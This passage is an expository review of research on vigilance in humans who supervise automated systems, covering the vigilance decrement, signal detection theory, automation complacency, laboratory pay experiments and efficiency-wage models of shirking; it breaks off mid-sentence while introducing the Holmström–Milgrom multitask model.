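# How pay, contract status and role design affect vigilance in human supervision of automated systems

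## Why people lose attention when they watch automated systems

Vigilance means keeping attention on a task to notice rare, unpredictable events. Several kinds of paid work depend on it. Safety drivers in self-driving cars must take over if the car makes a mistake. Remote assistants answer requests for guidance from driverless taxis. Airport screeners check X-ray images of bags, very few of which hold anything dangerous, and doctors and other professionals check AI recommendations that are usually right.

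People monitor automated systems imperfectly, and they tend to get worse at it as a watch goes on. They detect fewer problems or respond more slowly, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Employers can change only some of its causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the conditions for effective oversight into human factors such as skill and motivation, technical factors such as system reliability and display design, and organisational factors such as time, resources and clear responsibilities. Pay, contract status and role design belong to the human and organisational groups.

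Pay includes the size of the wage and the rule that sets it. A firm can offer a fixed wage, contingent pay (which depends on measured performance), or an efficiency wage, which exceeds what the worker could get elsewhere and so makes the job costly to lose. Contract status is the worker's legal relation to the firm. The worker may be a direct employee, a fixed-term or agency worker, or an employee of an outside contractor. Role design is the content and organisation of the job, including its tasks, session length, breaks, staffing, authority, feedback and supervision. A firm that outsources monitoring to a contractor may change the wage, the shifts and the supervisor all at once, so researchers can seldom tell which change mattered by simply comparing two workforces. Employers may be unable to control other causes of inattention, which psychologists began to look for in the 1940s.

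### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that marked German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume on the crews of armoured vehicles, these men had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. It is therefore unlikely that they missed blips because they didn't care.

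The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he replaced the radar screen with a simpler laboratory task. In his clock test, published in 1948, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 double jumps per half-hour, while Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 in 20 minutes. At either rate, no more than one movement in a hundred was a double jump. A session usually lasted two hours.

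Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Later experiments produced curves of a similar shape, but overall accuracy differed. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review by psychologists at Dalhousie University of 75 years of research, reproduces three of these curves. In the one with the highest accuracy, watchers missed about 15 signals in 100 at the start and about 25 by the end. In the other two, they missed roughly 30 in 100 at the start and nearly half by the end.

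Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that for stationary signals the decline in vigilance was small and essentially complete within about 35 minutes. The decline was larger for moving signals, which he attributed to tired eyes. If most of the decline comes in the first half-hour, cutting a shift from eight hours to six will do little to prevent it, though it may reduce fatigue. Teichner also sharply criticised the studies. Most gave participants hardly any practice and tested them only once or twice, so their volunteers were very different from a safety driver in a second year on the job. He suspected, partly from having been a subject himself, that motivation drops with each further session.

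The decline also occurs in animals, not only in bored employees. In an experiment that the Dalhousie psychologists describe, the share of targets that jumping spiders detected fell from about 57 per cent to about 40 per cent over three periods of roughly four minutes each.

Mackworth also varied the conditions of the watch, which provides the first evidence here on role design. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Another group, who had to listen for a telephone call while watching the clock, did worse overall but improved sharply when the call came, an hour in, with a message to try harder. A further group was told in advance to expect more signals after an hour, when a supposed aircraft would enter a danger zone. Shalev reports that this briefing made no difference. It is unclear whether the telephone message worked because of its content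 or simply because it broke the monotony. *The vigilance decrement* treats it as an interruption, and notes that in Mackworth's work urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, whereas feedback on performance did help. The same review covers a 1958 experiment by Jenkins that supports the idea that interruptions matter. In it, a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed targets and the slowing of responses.

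### Sensitivity and criterion

A watcher who reports fewer signals late in a watch may have become worse at telling signals from noise, or may be just as good at it but want more evidence before reporting a signal. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits.

The theory assumes that every event leaves an impression of some strength on the observer. Impressions from noise form one bell curve and impressions from real signals form another, further up the scale, and the two overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever an impression exceeds some cut-off. Let H be the hit rate, the share of real signals that the person reports, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals that the person reports by mistake. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is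 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a higher value means the observer is more reluctant to report a signal.

Suppose that a watcher starts with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and that the hit rate later falls to 0.74. What has happened depends entirely on the false alarms:

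| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, false alarms unchanged | 0.74 | 0.05 | 2.29 | 0.50 |
| Later, fewer false alarms | 0.74 | 0.02 | 2.70 | 0.71 |

If the false-alarm rate is unchanged, the watcher has lost sensitivity. The value of c also rises in this case, but only because the signal and noise curves have moved closer together, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. The cut-off has not moved relative to the noise. If the false-alarm rate has fallen to 0.02, sensitivity is almost the same as at the start, and the watcher has become stricter about what to report. A supervisor who counted only misses could not distinguish the two cases.

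Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers become less able to detect signals or only less willing to report them. That year Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion for reporting and no loss of sensitivity, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock task, found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Parasuraman tried to reconcile these results by suggesting that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them.

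People make so few false alarms in many vigilance tasks that it is hard to tell whether they have become less sensitive to targets or only stricter about reporting them. If the true false-alarm rate falls from five in a thousand to one in a thousand, a short experiment may record zero both times, and a watcher who has only become stricter will appear less sensitive. Thomson and colleagues raised this objection in 2016. They added decoys that resembled the targets to produce enough false alarms to measure. When they analysed only the responses to targets and decoys, the loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the stricter criterion remained. Other researchers replied that they had ignored large parts of the older literature. Using a different method, McCarley and Yamani found in 2021 that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and outright lapses became more common. Román-Caballero and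 colleagues applied that method to a large existing data set the next year and found an increase in lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. The evidence that watchers adopt a stricter criterion is therefore fairly solid, but whether they also become less sensitive remains an open question.

Neither d′ (sensitivity) nor c (response bias) describes lapses of attention. A person who looks away, dozes or thinks about something else reports nothing for a while, so they make no hits or false alarms. In averaged results, this looks like a mix of lower sensitivity and greater caution.

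The distinction matters to employers because they control much of what sets the criterion, which depends on what the watcher expects to see and on what follows from a right or wrong report. A safety driver who is reprimanded for every needless takeover has a reason to wait for more evidence. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and argued that much of the decrement occurs because people first overestimate how common signals are and then cut back their reports to match the true rate. Training can change what people expect. Several experiments summarised in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, however common signals were in the later test. Supervision or a stronger motive might also reduce lapses. If perception is what fails, it is harder to see how a bonus could improve it.

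### Three explanations and what they imply about pay

*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) gives three explanations for the decline in vigilance, each with a different implication for reward.

Resource theorists hold that attention draws on a limited pool, which sustained watching drains and only rest refills. Tasks that demand more attention, such as those with blurred images or a memory load, produce steeper declines in performance, which supports this view. Mackworth's half-hour break also fits the theory, but his telephone call fits badly, since those participants improved without any rest. If the theory is right, money cannot refill the pool. Eager watchers might even drain it faster, so that they perform better at the start of a shift but decline more over its course.

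The second possible explanation, which its proponents call the mindlessness theory, is under-stimulation. On this account, a monotonous task fails to engage the system that directs attention, and the mind wanders. Studies have linked lapses to thoughts unrelated to the task and to the brain activity that accompanies them. If the theory is right, reward and more varied work should both help by giving people a reason to engage. The evidence on variety is mixed. Jerison gave observers three displays to monitor instead of one, and their performance declined from the first signal. But Adams and his colleagues used between 6 and 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers missed many signals throughout.

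The opportunity-cost model holds that attention and working memory can serve only a few tasks at a time but are not depleted by use. Keeping them on a dull task means giving up other uses for them, such as planning the evening. When those alternatives become more valuable than watching, the person feels the task as effort and their attention shifts. The related resource control theory proposes that people gradually relax their control and return to mind-wandering, the state they prefer.

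If attention lapses because of opportunity cost, the timing of a reward matters as much as its size. A bonus earned in small instalments motivates the watcher less towards the end of the session, when little remains to be won or lost. A single large stake that could fall due at any moment keeps its value throughout, so attention should hold up better. By the same reasoning, a flat hourly wage, however generous, adds nothing to the value of watching the screen at any given moment unless the worker believes that a lapse could lead to dismissal. In that case, an efficiency wage and the security of the contract might also affect attention.

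Resource theory and the opportunity-cost model therefore predict different effects from a reward that stays constant until the end of the watch, and psychologists have used laboratory payments to test them against each other. These tests have to separate the overall level of performance from its change over time, because pay might improve performance throughout a shift without reducing the drop between the first half-hour and the last. Esterman and colleagues describe a hybrid theory in which under-stimulation determines the overall level and depletion determines the decline.

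The Dalhousie psychologists doubt that any one account can explain the loss of attention by itself. They think each contains some truth, and that several causes operate together in proportions that vary with the task. If so, the same pay scheme could affect attention differently at a fast-moving X-ray belt than on an empty motorway at night.

### Automation complacency

Unlike the clock that Mackworth's participants watched, an automated system does a job for the people supervising it, usually well. This adds the problem of automation complacency, which has less to do with how long people have been watching and means that they check the system less because it has been working well.

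In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They steered a target and managed fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions and corrected those it detected. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

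For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of the 16 malfunctions caught in every block (87.5 per cent) or 9 of the 16 (56.25 per cent). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. The researchers expected constant reliability to cause more complacency than variable reliability. They based this hypothesis on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving in the same way.

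The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the next 11, the people with variable automation caught significantly more of the computer's failures. Their detection rate exceeded 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. The researchers switched off the automated monitoring for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

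The result is persuasive because both groups had done equally well when they monitored the gauges by hand, and the better performers had not neglected the steering or the fuel. Surprisingly, performance within the constant group did not differ significantly whether the computer missed two malfunctions per block or seven. How consistently the computer performed seems to have mattered more than how well it performed. But the study took place in a laboratory, with 12 people in each main condition, and a computer that misses one malfunction in eight is far less reliable than anything a firm would put on the road. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is between 99 and 100 per cent reliable, but they did not test this.

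Complacency also depended on how much else people had to do. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether reliability was constant or variable. However, Mackworth's participants had only the clock to watch, and their attention faded within half an hour. Removing a watcher's other tasks may therefore prevent complacency but make the job monotonous enough for attention to fade.

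*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent and that simple practice does not prevent this. As machines improve, failures become rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers have studied this tendency, called the prevalence effect, in experiments on baggage search.

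## Laboratory experiments that paid people to stay alert

Money could improve vigilance throughout a watch or keep it from declining as the watch goes on. Suppose that a screener catches 85 of every 100 dangerous items at the start of a watch and 70 at the end. One bonus might raise those figures to 90 and 75, leaving the decline just as large. Another might make no difference at the start but keep the figure at 85 until the end. The employer could schedule longer watches with the second bonus, but with the first would still need to relieve the screener as often as before.

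Most of the direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which psychologists rewarded volunteers. They compared average performance with and without the reward, and also compared the slope of the decline, which is how fast performance fell during the session. A reward that affects one of these measures often does not affect the other.

### Small payments for each response

In 1964 Bergum and Lehr published an experiment in which they paid people for the signals they detected. The payments helped at first, but when the researchers stopped paying, the people who had earned money did worse than a control group that had never been paid. Perhaps people who have earned something for each detection come to feel that an unpaid one isn't worth the effort. If so, an employer who tries a bonus and then cancels it could end up with less attentive staff than before, although one old laboratory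 study is weak evidence for that.

Later researchers looked more closely at what happens while a reward is in effect. Esterman and colleagues use a task in which photographs fade into one another about every 0.8 seconds. Participants press a key when the photograph shows a city, as nine in ten do, and hold back when it shows a mountain. Pressing soon becomes automatic, so a lapse of attention usually shows up as a key press for a mountain.

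In 2014 they gave this task to four groups of about 18 people. One group received no reward, a second could shorten the session by performing well, a third earned money for good performance, and a fourth earned money and periodically saw its total. All three rewarded groups were more accurate than the unrewarded group and responded at a steadier pace. But sensitivity fell over time in all four groups, at statistically indistinguishable rates.

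The effect of payment size seems to follow the same pattern. Massar and colleagues offered nothing, a little or a lot for each fast response, and performance varied with the amount, according to *The cortical oscillatory patterns associated with varying levels of reward*. But Gergelyfi and colleagues found that performance declined at the same rate whether the reward was low or high.

*Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants*, a narrative review, describes a version of the city-and-mountain task in which the same people alternated between rewarded and unrewarded blocks. Accuracy was higher in the rewarded blocks. Bergum and Lehr's result shows why this design needs a comparison group that never expects money. Without one, the difference could arise because payment raised accuracy in the rewarded blocks or because its absence lowered accuracy in the others.

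### A single large loss

In 2016 Esterman and colleagues tested whether their rewards had failed to slow the decline because small instalments leave less and less at stake. They compared two payment rules that both started participants with $18. Under the first, participants lost 25 cents each time they pressed at a mountain. Under the second, they would lose the entire $18 if they pressed at a single mountain with a green outline, which would appear at a time they could not predict. In fact it always appeared after ten minutes, and the researchers analysed only those ten minutes.

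Each participant did the task twice. Two groups did it once under each rule, in opposite orders. Of two further groups of 18, one had no reward the first time and the other had the $18 rule, and both had the $18 rule the second time. The table shows the average change per minute in sensitivity (d′).

| Group | First session | Change per minute | Second session | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
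| 1 | Small losses | −0.08 | $18 loss | −0.01 |
| 2 | $18 loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 3 | No reward | −0.11 | $18 loss | 0.00 |
| 4 | $18 loss | −0.03 | $18 loss | +0.02 |

The decline disappeared in all three groups that faced the $18 loss in their second session. Practice alone cannot explain this, because the second group had also practised and still declined under small losses. The improvement also does not seem to depend on the contrast with smaller stakes, since the fourth group never experienced smaller stakes.

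When the $18 rule came first, the results conflicted. The second group declined as steeply as people with no reward, and the fourth did not decline significantly. But the fourth group had so few people that its first-session figures are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a loss of about 0.075 a minute, which is nearly as steep as the decline under small losses. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar task makes extra demands on memory and attention, which motivation cannot offset until people have had some practice.

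Average performance was similar under the two payment rules, and better under both than in the unrewarded group in the 2014 study. Changing when the money was at risk therefore affected how much performance declined over time but had little effect on its average level. Under the $18 rule, an error on an ordinary mountain cost nothing, yet practised participants kept avoiding such errors, presumably because they could not know when the mountain that could cost them money would appear. Esterman and colleagues propose trying the same principle in baggage screening, passport checks and reading medical scans. They also acknowledge that ten minutes is short and that performance might have declined later.

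### Bonuses for people who are already tired

Another way to test the effect of money is to let people tire first. In *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability*, Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues (2019) had participants watch for short lines among longer ones for 80 minutes without a break. A line flashed every two seconds, and one in five was short. The researchers adjusted the length of the short lines for each person so that everyone detected about 80 per cent of them at the start. They tested 30 people at the University of Amsterdam and analysed data from 21, excluding most of the others because of problems with the brain recordings.

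Accuracy fell for 20 to 30 minutes and then levelled off. After an hour, participants saw a message on the screen offering €30 to anyone who outperformed at least 65 per cent of the others over the remaining 20 minutes. Those who were not taking part for course credit earned €7 an hour, so the prize was worth more than four hours of basic pay. Motivation ratings, which had dropped by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, returned to at least their initial level.

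Performance recovered less fully. Accuracy, scored from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, had fallen by 0.053 over the first hour. It regained 0.024, a little under half of the loss, in the ten minutes after the announcement. In the last ten minutes it dropped to 0.062 below its starting point, the lowest score of the session. The bonus raised the share of short lines that people detected by about eight percentage points, but only for a while.

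All 21 participants received the offer, so the study had no unpaid comparison group. Reading the message also gave them a break of up to a minute. Reteig and colleagues doubt that the break explains the recovery, because in an earlier experiment with a similar task, a one-minute break helped after 20 minutes but not after 30. They also note that false alarms were so rare, at about 3 per cent, that part of the improvement could have come from participants being more willing to report a target.

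In other experiments, performance recovered further. When Hopstaken and colleagues offered an incentive after two hours, both performance and pupil response, a sign of arousal, recovered. However, Reteig and colleagues note that this study and similar ones took only one measurement after the offer. Their own study would have missed the final drop in performance if it had stopped ten minutes after the announcement.

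Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, tested whether money helps people as much when they are fresh as when they are tired. Twenty people spent two hours and 20 minutes identifying the middle letter in strings of five, with a new string every three seconds. The researchers paid for correct answers only in the second and sixth of the seven 20-minute blocks. Participants could earn up to 100 yuan on top of a basic 50, but only if they averaged more than 90 per cent correct in the paid blocks.

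Payment made almost no difference early on but a clear difference later. Accuracy was 93 per cent in the unpaid first block and 94 per cent in the paid second block. It had fallen to 88 per cent by the fifth block and returned to 94 per cent in the sixth, when payment resumed. The early bonus may have had little effect because participants were already so accurate that they had little room to improve.

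The later result also calls for some caution, because by the fifth block participants had worked for 80 minutes and had also gone three blocks without pay after earning money in one. Some of the fall could be a slump like the one Bergum and Lehr saw after they stopped paying, and the sixth block could partly reflect a recovery from it. Liu and colleagues had no group that worked unpaid throughout, so they cannot separate the effect of time on the task from the effect of losing pay.

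### Early release as a reward

Several psychologists have used time as the reward, because volunteers often want to leave more than they want a few dollars. In *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention*, Garner, Shuman and Robison (2024) ran two experiments with a simple reaction task. They told one group, but not the control group, that the length of the session would depend partly on its performance. Reaction times lengthened in both groups, but less steeply in the group that could earn time off. That group also reported steadier motivation and alertness, and the difference in alertness statistically accounted for its smaller decline in performance.

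This conflicts with the 2014 result of Esterman and colleagues, in which a shorter session improved overall performance but did not slow its decline over time. It conflicts even more with an earlier experiment by one of the same researchers. *Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives* (Robison, 2018) had 111 students at the University of Oregon press a key as soon as an on-screen stopwatch started. The task lasted about half an hour, and everyone was given the goal of averaging under 300 milliseconds. For reaching it, one group would receive $10 and another could skip the second half of an hour-long session. The third group had no incentive.

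Neither the chance to leave early nor the chance to win cash changed the students' overall performance or how much it declined. Average reaction times rose from 346 milliseconds in the first of five blocks to 380 in the last, and the pattern was similar in all three groups. Yet the students who could leave early said they felt more alert and motivated than those who could win cash. Self-reported effort therefore appears to be a poor substitute for measured performance.

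The payment rule may explain the difference between these experiments. Garner and colleagues used a piece rate, so good performance gradually brought the end closer. Robison set a single threshold that the average student had already missed in the first block. Someone who sees little chance of reaching a target has little to gain from further effort, however attractive the prize. The control group was also a demanding comparison, because it had the same goal and the same information about its progress. In an earlier experiment in the series, Robison had found that this information alone made responses faster, although it did not slow the decline in performance.

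### Rewards from another task, and feedback without rewards

The studies so far assume that people pay attention because it earns them something. In *Rewards Transiently and Automatically Enhance Sustained Attention* (2025), Trach, deBettencourt and colleagues tested a reward that did not depend on attention. In their first experiment, 28 Yale students pressed keys to report the colour of two shapes, which was the same on 90 per cent of trials. Every 20 seconds or so the shapes turned black and the students chose one, as if choosing between two slot machines. A win showed two yellow stars and "+1", and a loss showed two red crosses and "+0". The points were not worth any money.

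After a win, students were about five percentage points more accurate on the rare colour than after a loss, and their responses to the common colour were more regular. The benefit was strongest in the first few seconds. Accuracy still declined over the 50-minute session. Trach and colleagues found the short-lived effect again in a second experiment. In a third, with 135 people, it appeared even when participants received rewards without making a choice.

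They conclude that a reward briefly raises general arousal or motivation, whether or not it makes attention more valuable. But the experiment compared winning with not winning, so some of the difference could come from the red crosses putting people off. Either way, an effect that lasts for seconds could help only if rewards arrived throughout the watch, so a monthly bonus would have to work in some other way.

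Performance feedback can also flatten the decline without payment. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) asked students to press a key whenever a faint character was a zero rather than a D or a reversed D. The task stopped for ten seconds after every 90 characters. During the break, one group saw their accuracy on those 90 characters and the other saw only a countdown, so both had the same rest.

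In the first experiment, with 595 students and a nine-minute task, d′ fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by only 0.03 with it. In the second, 99 students did the task for 18 minutes. Feedback again improved overall performance and slowed its decline, but did not stop it. In the third experiment, with 281 students at the University of Notre Dame, feedback affected neither overall performance nor its decline. These students performed better from the start and scored higher on reasoning tests than those in the first experiment. Robison and colleagues then looked at individual scores and found that feedback helped the lowest scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. This may explain the third result, but the explanation is tentative because they had not planned the analysis and the third experiment took place at a different university.

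The benefits of feedback may also last longer than those of payment once either is withdrawn. In several older studies that Robison and colleagues review, people who had trained with feedback continued to perform better after it stopped. For example, soldiers who had practised detecting roadside bombs with feedback later outperformed those who had practised without it, although both groups' performance still declined during the test. One interpretation is that feedback, unlike payment, teaches people to notice when their attention is slipping, a skill they keep.

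### Fatigue or a change of priorities

Resource theorists can easily explain why a reward improves overall performance by saying that people devote more of their limited attention to the task. Robison and colleagues argue that a slower decline is harder for them to explain, because extra effort without extra rest should deplete attention at least as fast. On this reasoning, the results with early release, feedback and the $18 loss are evidence against depletion being the only cause of the decline. They fit better with the opportunity-cost model, which attributes the decline to a change of priorities.

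If performance recovers when a bonus is announced late in a session, that does not rule out depletion, because the person's capacity may be only partly depleted. Suppose that performance equals a person's capacity multiplied by the share of it that they give to the task. At the start, capacity is 1 and the share is 0.7, so performance is 0.7. After an hour, capacity has fallen to 0.8 and boredom has reduced the share to 0.6, so performance is 0.48. A bonus that raises the share to 0.85 would bring performance back to 0.68, nearly its original value, although the person has lost a fifth of their capacity. If capacity then fell to 0.65, the same share would yield only 0.55.

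These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the 80-minute study, in which performance partly recovered and then collapsed. Reteig and colleagues think the collapse suggests that depletion may still have played a role, since participants could not keep up their performance despite a strong incentive. Liu and colleagues' brain recordings also suggest a role for depletion. Late in the session, the bonus restored the strength of an electrical response linked to attention, but not its speed. Participants were still slower to evaluate the stimuli, even though their accuracy had returned to normal.

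The opportunity-cost model is also compatible with the collapse. Participants may have reconsidered whether €30 was worth another ten minutes, especially if they doubted they would beat two-thirds of the others. Their motivation ratings are consistent with this. The final rating was about 1.3 points lower than the one just after the offer, though not significantly below the one at the start of the session. So motivation was falling again when performance collapsed, and the study cannot show which decline came first.

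Some theorists combine the two accounts by treating people's remaining energy as one of the things they weigh in deciding how hard to try, which makes it harder to tell the theories apart by offering money. *Advances in vigilance research*, a September 2026 editorial by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, still described the cause of the decrement as unexplained after more than 75 years of research. The experiments do rule out the simplest version of each theory. The decrement is not a fixed consequence of time on the task, because some rewards and some kinds of feedback reduce it. It is also not purely a matter of willingness, because if it were, a prize worth four hours' pay should have helped the volunteers in Amsterdam more than it did.

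### From the laboratory to a job

Employers would need these payment schemes to work for much longer than the experiments, which lasted between nine minutes and two hours and 20 minutes. The experiment that removed the decline most convincingly measured only ten minutes at a time. A given sum may have less effect over a longer watch, since Massar and colleagues found that people value a reward less when they have to sustain attention for longer to get it. More encouragingly, participants in a 1962 experiment on reward and feedback by Sipowicz, Ware and Baker maintained their attention for over two hours, though that is still much shorter than a working day.

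Signals were also far more common than in most monitoring jobs. Mountains made up 10 per cent of the photographs, zeros 17 per cent of the characters and short lines 20 per cent of the lines. In the reaction tasks, every trial required a response. Someone who supervises a reliable machine may wait hours for a single failure, so they would rarely earn a payment for detecting one. The prospect of one large loss depends less on frequent signals, but people would have to keep believing in it through many uneventful shifts.

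In every experiment a computer had the right answer to each trial and could score it at once. An employer usually learns about a missed signal only if it leads to an accident or a complaint, or if the signal was a known error or threat planted as a test. The participants also detected signals themselves rather than supervising an automated system, so the experiments did not test automation complacency.

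The volunteers were mostly students, often in groups of 18 to 40, and many took part for course credit. Their careers were not at stake, and they could expect to finish within hours. The averages also hide large differences between people. *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age‐Related Differences in Sustained Attention* cites some studies in which participants stayed focused throughout and others in which their focus declined, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that the decline may be easier to see in a group than in an individual. A pay scheme that reduces the average decline could be helping only a few people who would otherwise lapse badly.

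Perhaps the largest gap in the evidence on wages is that none of these experiments compared a higher fixed payment with a lower one, though they varied bonuses, losses and session lengths. The nearest evidence comes from *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment*, in which people did a monotonous task for guaranteed pay. Those who had a short, interesting activity partway through put more effort into the dull task afterwards than those who had a neutral one, and performed slightly better, even when the researchers reduced the money on offer. This supports adding variety to the work, but it does not show whether a higher guaranteed payment would have helped.

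An efficiency wage should affect attention mainly by making dismissal costly. The $18 rule resembles it in one respect, since a participant could lose all the money through a single lapse at an unknown moment. But the students risked $18 and knew that the test would come within minutes, whereas a worker risks months of income and may reasonably doubt that anyone will notice a lapse.

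## Wage levels and contract status in truck driving and chemical plants

Few researchers have studied how wage levels or contract status affect people whose job is to supervise automated systems. The closest field evidence comes from truck drivers, petrochemical plant workers and Spanish employees in general, most of whom do not supervise automation. But like safety drivers, many of them can cause serious harm if they are careless for a moment, and their employers never learn of most of these lapses.

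The studies measure crashes and injuries, which can fall without workers being more vigilant. Higher pay may attract more careful applicants, an effect economists call selection. It may also reduce turnover, so workers gain more experience. Employers that pay more or hire directly may also train their staff better.

### The no-shirking condition

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked how much a firm must pay to stop people shirking when it cannot observe their effort all the time. In their model a worker either makes the required effort or makes none, and the firm fires anyone it catches making none. The wage it needs to pay, w, depends on these quantities:

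- e is the cost of effort to the worker, in dollars an hour. Someone with e = $2 would give up $2 an hour for the freedom to look at a phone instead of the road.
- q is the yearly rate at which the firm catches a person who shirks. If q = 1, a shirker lasts a year on average.
- b is the yearly rate at which the job ends anyway, for reasons unrelated to effort.
- r is the worker's discount rate, which reflects how much less a person values income that arrives later.
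- V is the value of being unemployed, including any benefits and the prospect of another job. The flow value, rV, is the hourly income that would be equally good.

Let J be the value of the job to someone who makes the effort, and S its value to someone who shirks. Each is like an asset whose return equals the income it brings in minus the expected loss if the job ends:

rJ = w − e − b(J − V)

rS = w − (b + q)(S − V)

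At the lowest wage that prevents shirking, J and S are equal. Subtracting one equation from the other then leaves q(J − V) = e, which means that the expected cost of getting caught exactly matches the effort saved. The job must therefore be worth e/q more than unemployment. Putting that into the first equation gives the no-shirking condition:

w ≥ rV + (r + b + q)e/q

The right-hand side also equals rV + e + (r + b)e/q, so the wage has to match the worker's alternatives, compensate for the effort, and include a premium that makes the job worth keeping.

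Suppose that rV is $15 an hour, e is $2 and r is 0.05. The first two parts of the wage then come to $17, and the premium depends on how often the firm catches shirkers and how long the job lasts:

| | Lasting job (b = 0.05) | One-year contract (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm catches a shirker after one year on average (q = 1) | $17.20 | $19.10 |
| Firm catches a shirker after ten years on average (q = 0.1) | $19.00 | $38.00 |

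In a lasting job with frequent detection, the premium is 20 cents. Making detection ten times rarer raises it to $2, while shortening the job instead raises it to $2.10. Doing both raises it to $21, because the two effects multiply. A worker who will probably never get caught must stand to lose a lot if caught, and when the job will soon end anyway, that requires very high hourly pay.

This combination is likely when people supervise reliable machines. If nobody monitors the supervisor, a lapse is discovered only if the machine fails at that moment. So q, the yearly rate at which a shirker is caught, is at most 1 for a machine that fails once a year and 0.1 for one that fails once in ten years. As the machine becomes more reliable, the wage needed to keep its supervisor from shirking rises. Cameras and planted tests can prevent this by revealing lapses while the machine is working properly.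 An employer that uses one-year contracts but wants to pay only $19 would need a q of about 1.05, roughly ten times the maximum for the machine that fails once in ten years.

The figures for one-year contracts describe jobs that end at random, after a year on average. A contract with a fixed end date would give an even weaker incentive near its end, since a worker with a week left has only a week's premium to lose. The prospect of renewal could restore the incentive, but only if the employer bases renewal on how well the worker has performed.

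Shapiro and Stiglitz also assume that the firm never fires a worker who is making an effort. Mackworth's participants missed signals even when they were trying, so an employer that dismisses people for misses will dismiss some attentive ones. Suppose the machine fails once a year, a shirker misses every failure, an attentive worker misses 30 per cent, and any miss leads to dismissal. The attentive worker then has a 30 per cent risk of dismissal each year, compared with 100 per cent for the shirker. Under the same calculation as before, the wage needed rises from $17.20 to $18.14 in the lasting job and from $19.10 to $20.86 on the one-year contract.

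The worker's alternatives matter as much as the contract. Someone who could immediately get an identical job would lose nothing by being fired, so no wage would deter them from shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz use this point to explain why some unemployment persists. If every firm raises its wages, none pays more than its rivals, but the higher wages reduce hiring, so fired workers risk being unemployed. The expense of moving house, the effort of searching for work or the loss of a good reputation can also deter shirking.

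An employer who holds a deposit that workers forfeit for shirking, like the $18 in Esterman's experiment, could falsely accuse a diligent worker in order to keep the money, and outsiders would find it hard to judge who was right. This risk counts against deposits, even though they might seem cheaper than a high wage. Pay that rises with seniority also gives the employer a reason to treat workers unfairly, because the firm can save money by dismissing people just before the increase.

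The model implies that supervision and wages are substitutes, but tests of that prediction have had mixed results. Leonard (1987) found little evidence that firms with more supervisors per worker pay less, and Neal (1993) found that differences in monitoring did not explain why some industries pay more than others. Rebitzer (1995) found support for the prediction in the petrochemical industry. The model also leaves out selection, because it assumes that all workers are identical, and it assumes that people can simply choose to provide effort. The laboratory experiments suggest that people can only partly choose to stay attentive.

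### Rewards for the tasks an employer can measure

If an employer cannot observe attention, it may be tempted to reward something it can observe. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why this can backfire. In a simple version of their model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that it cannot. A unit of effort is equally tiring on either task. The worker receives a fixed sum s plus a bonus of α for each unit of effort on the measured task, and so ends up with

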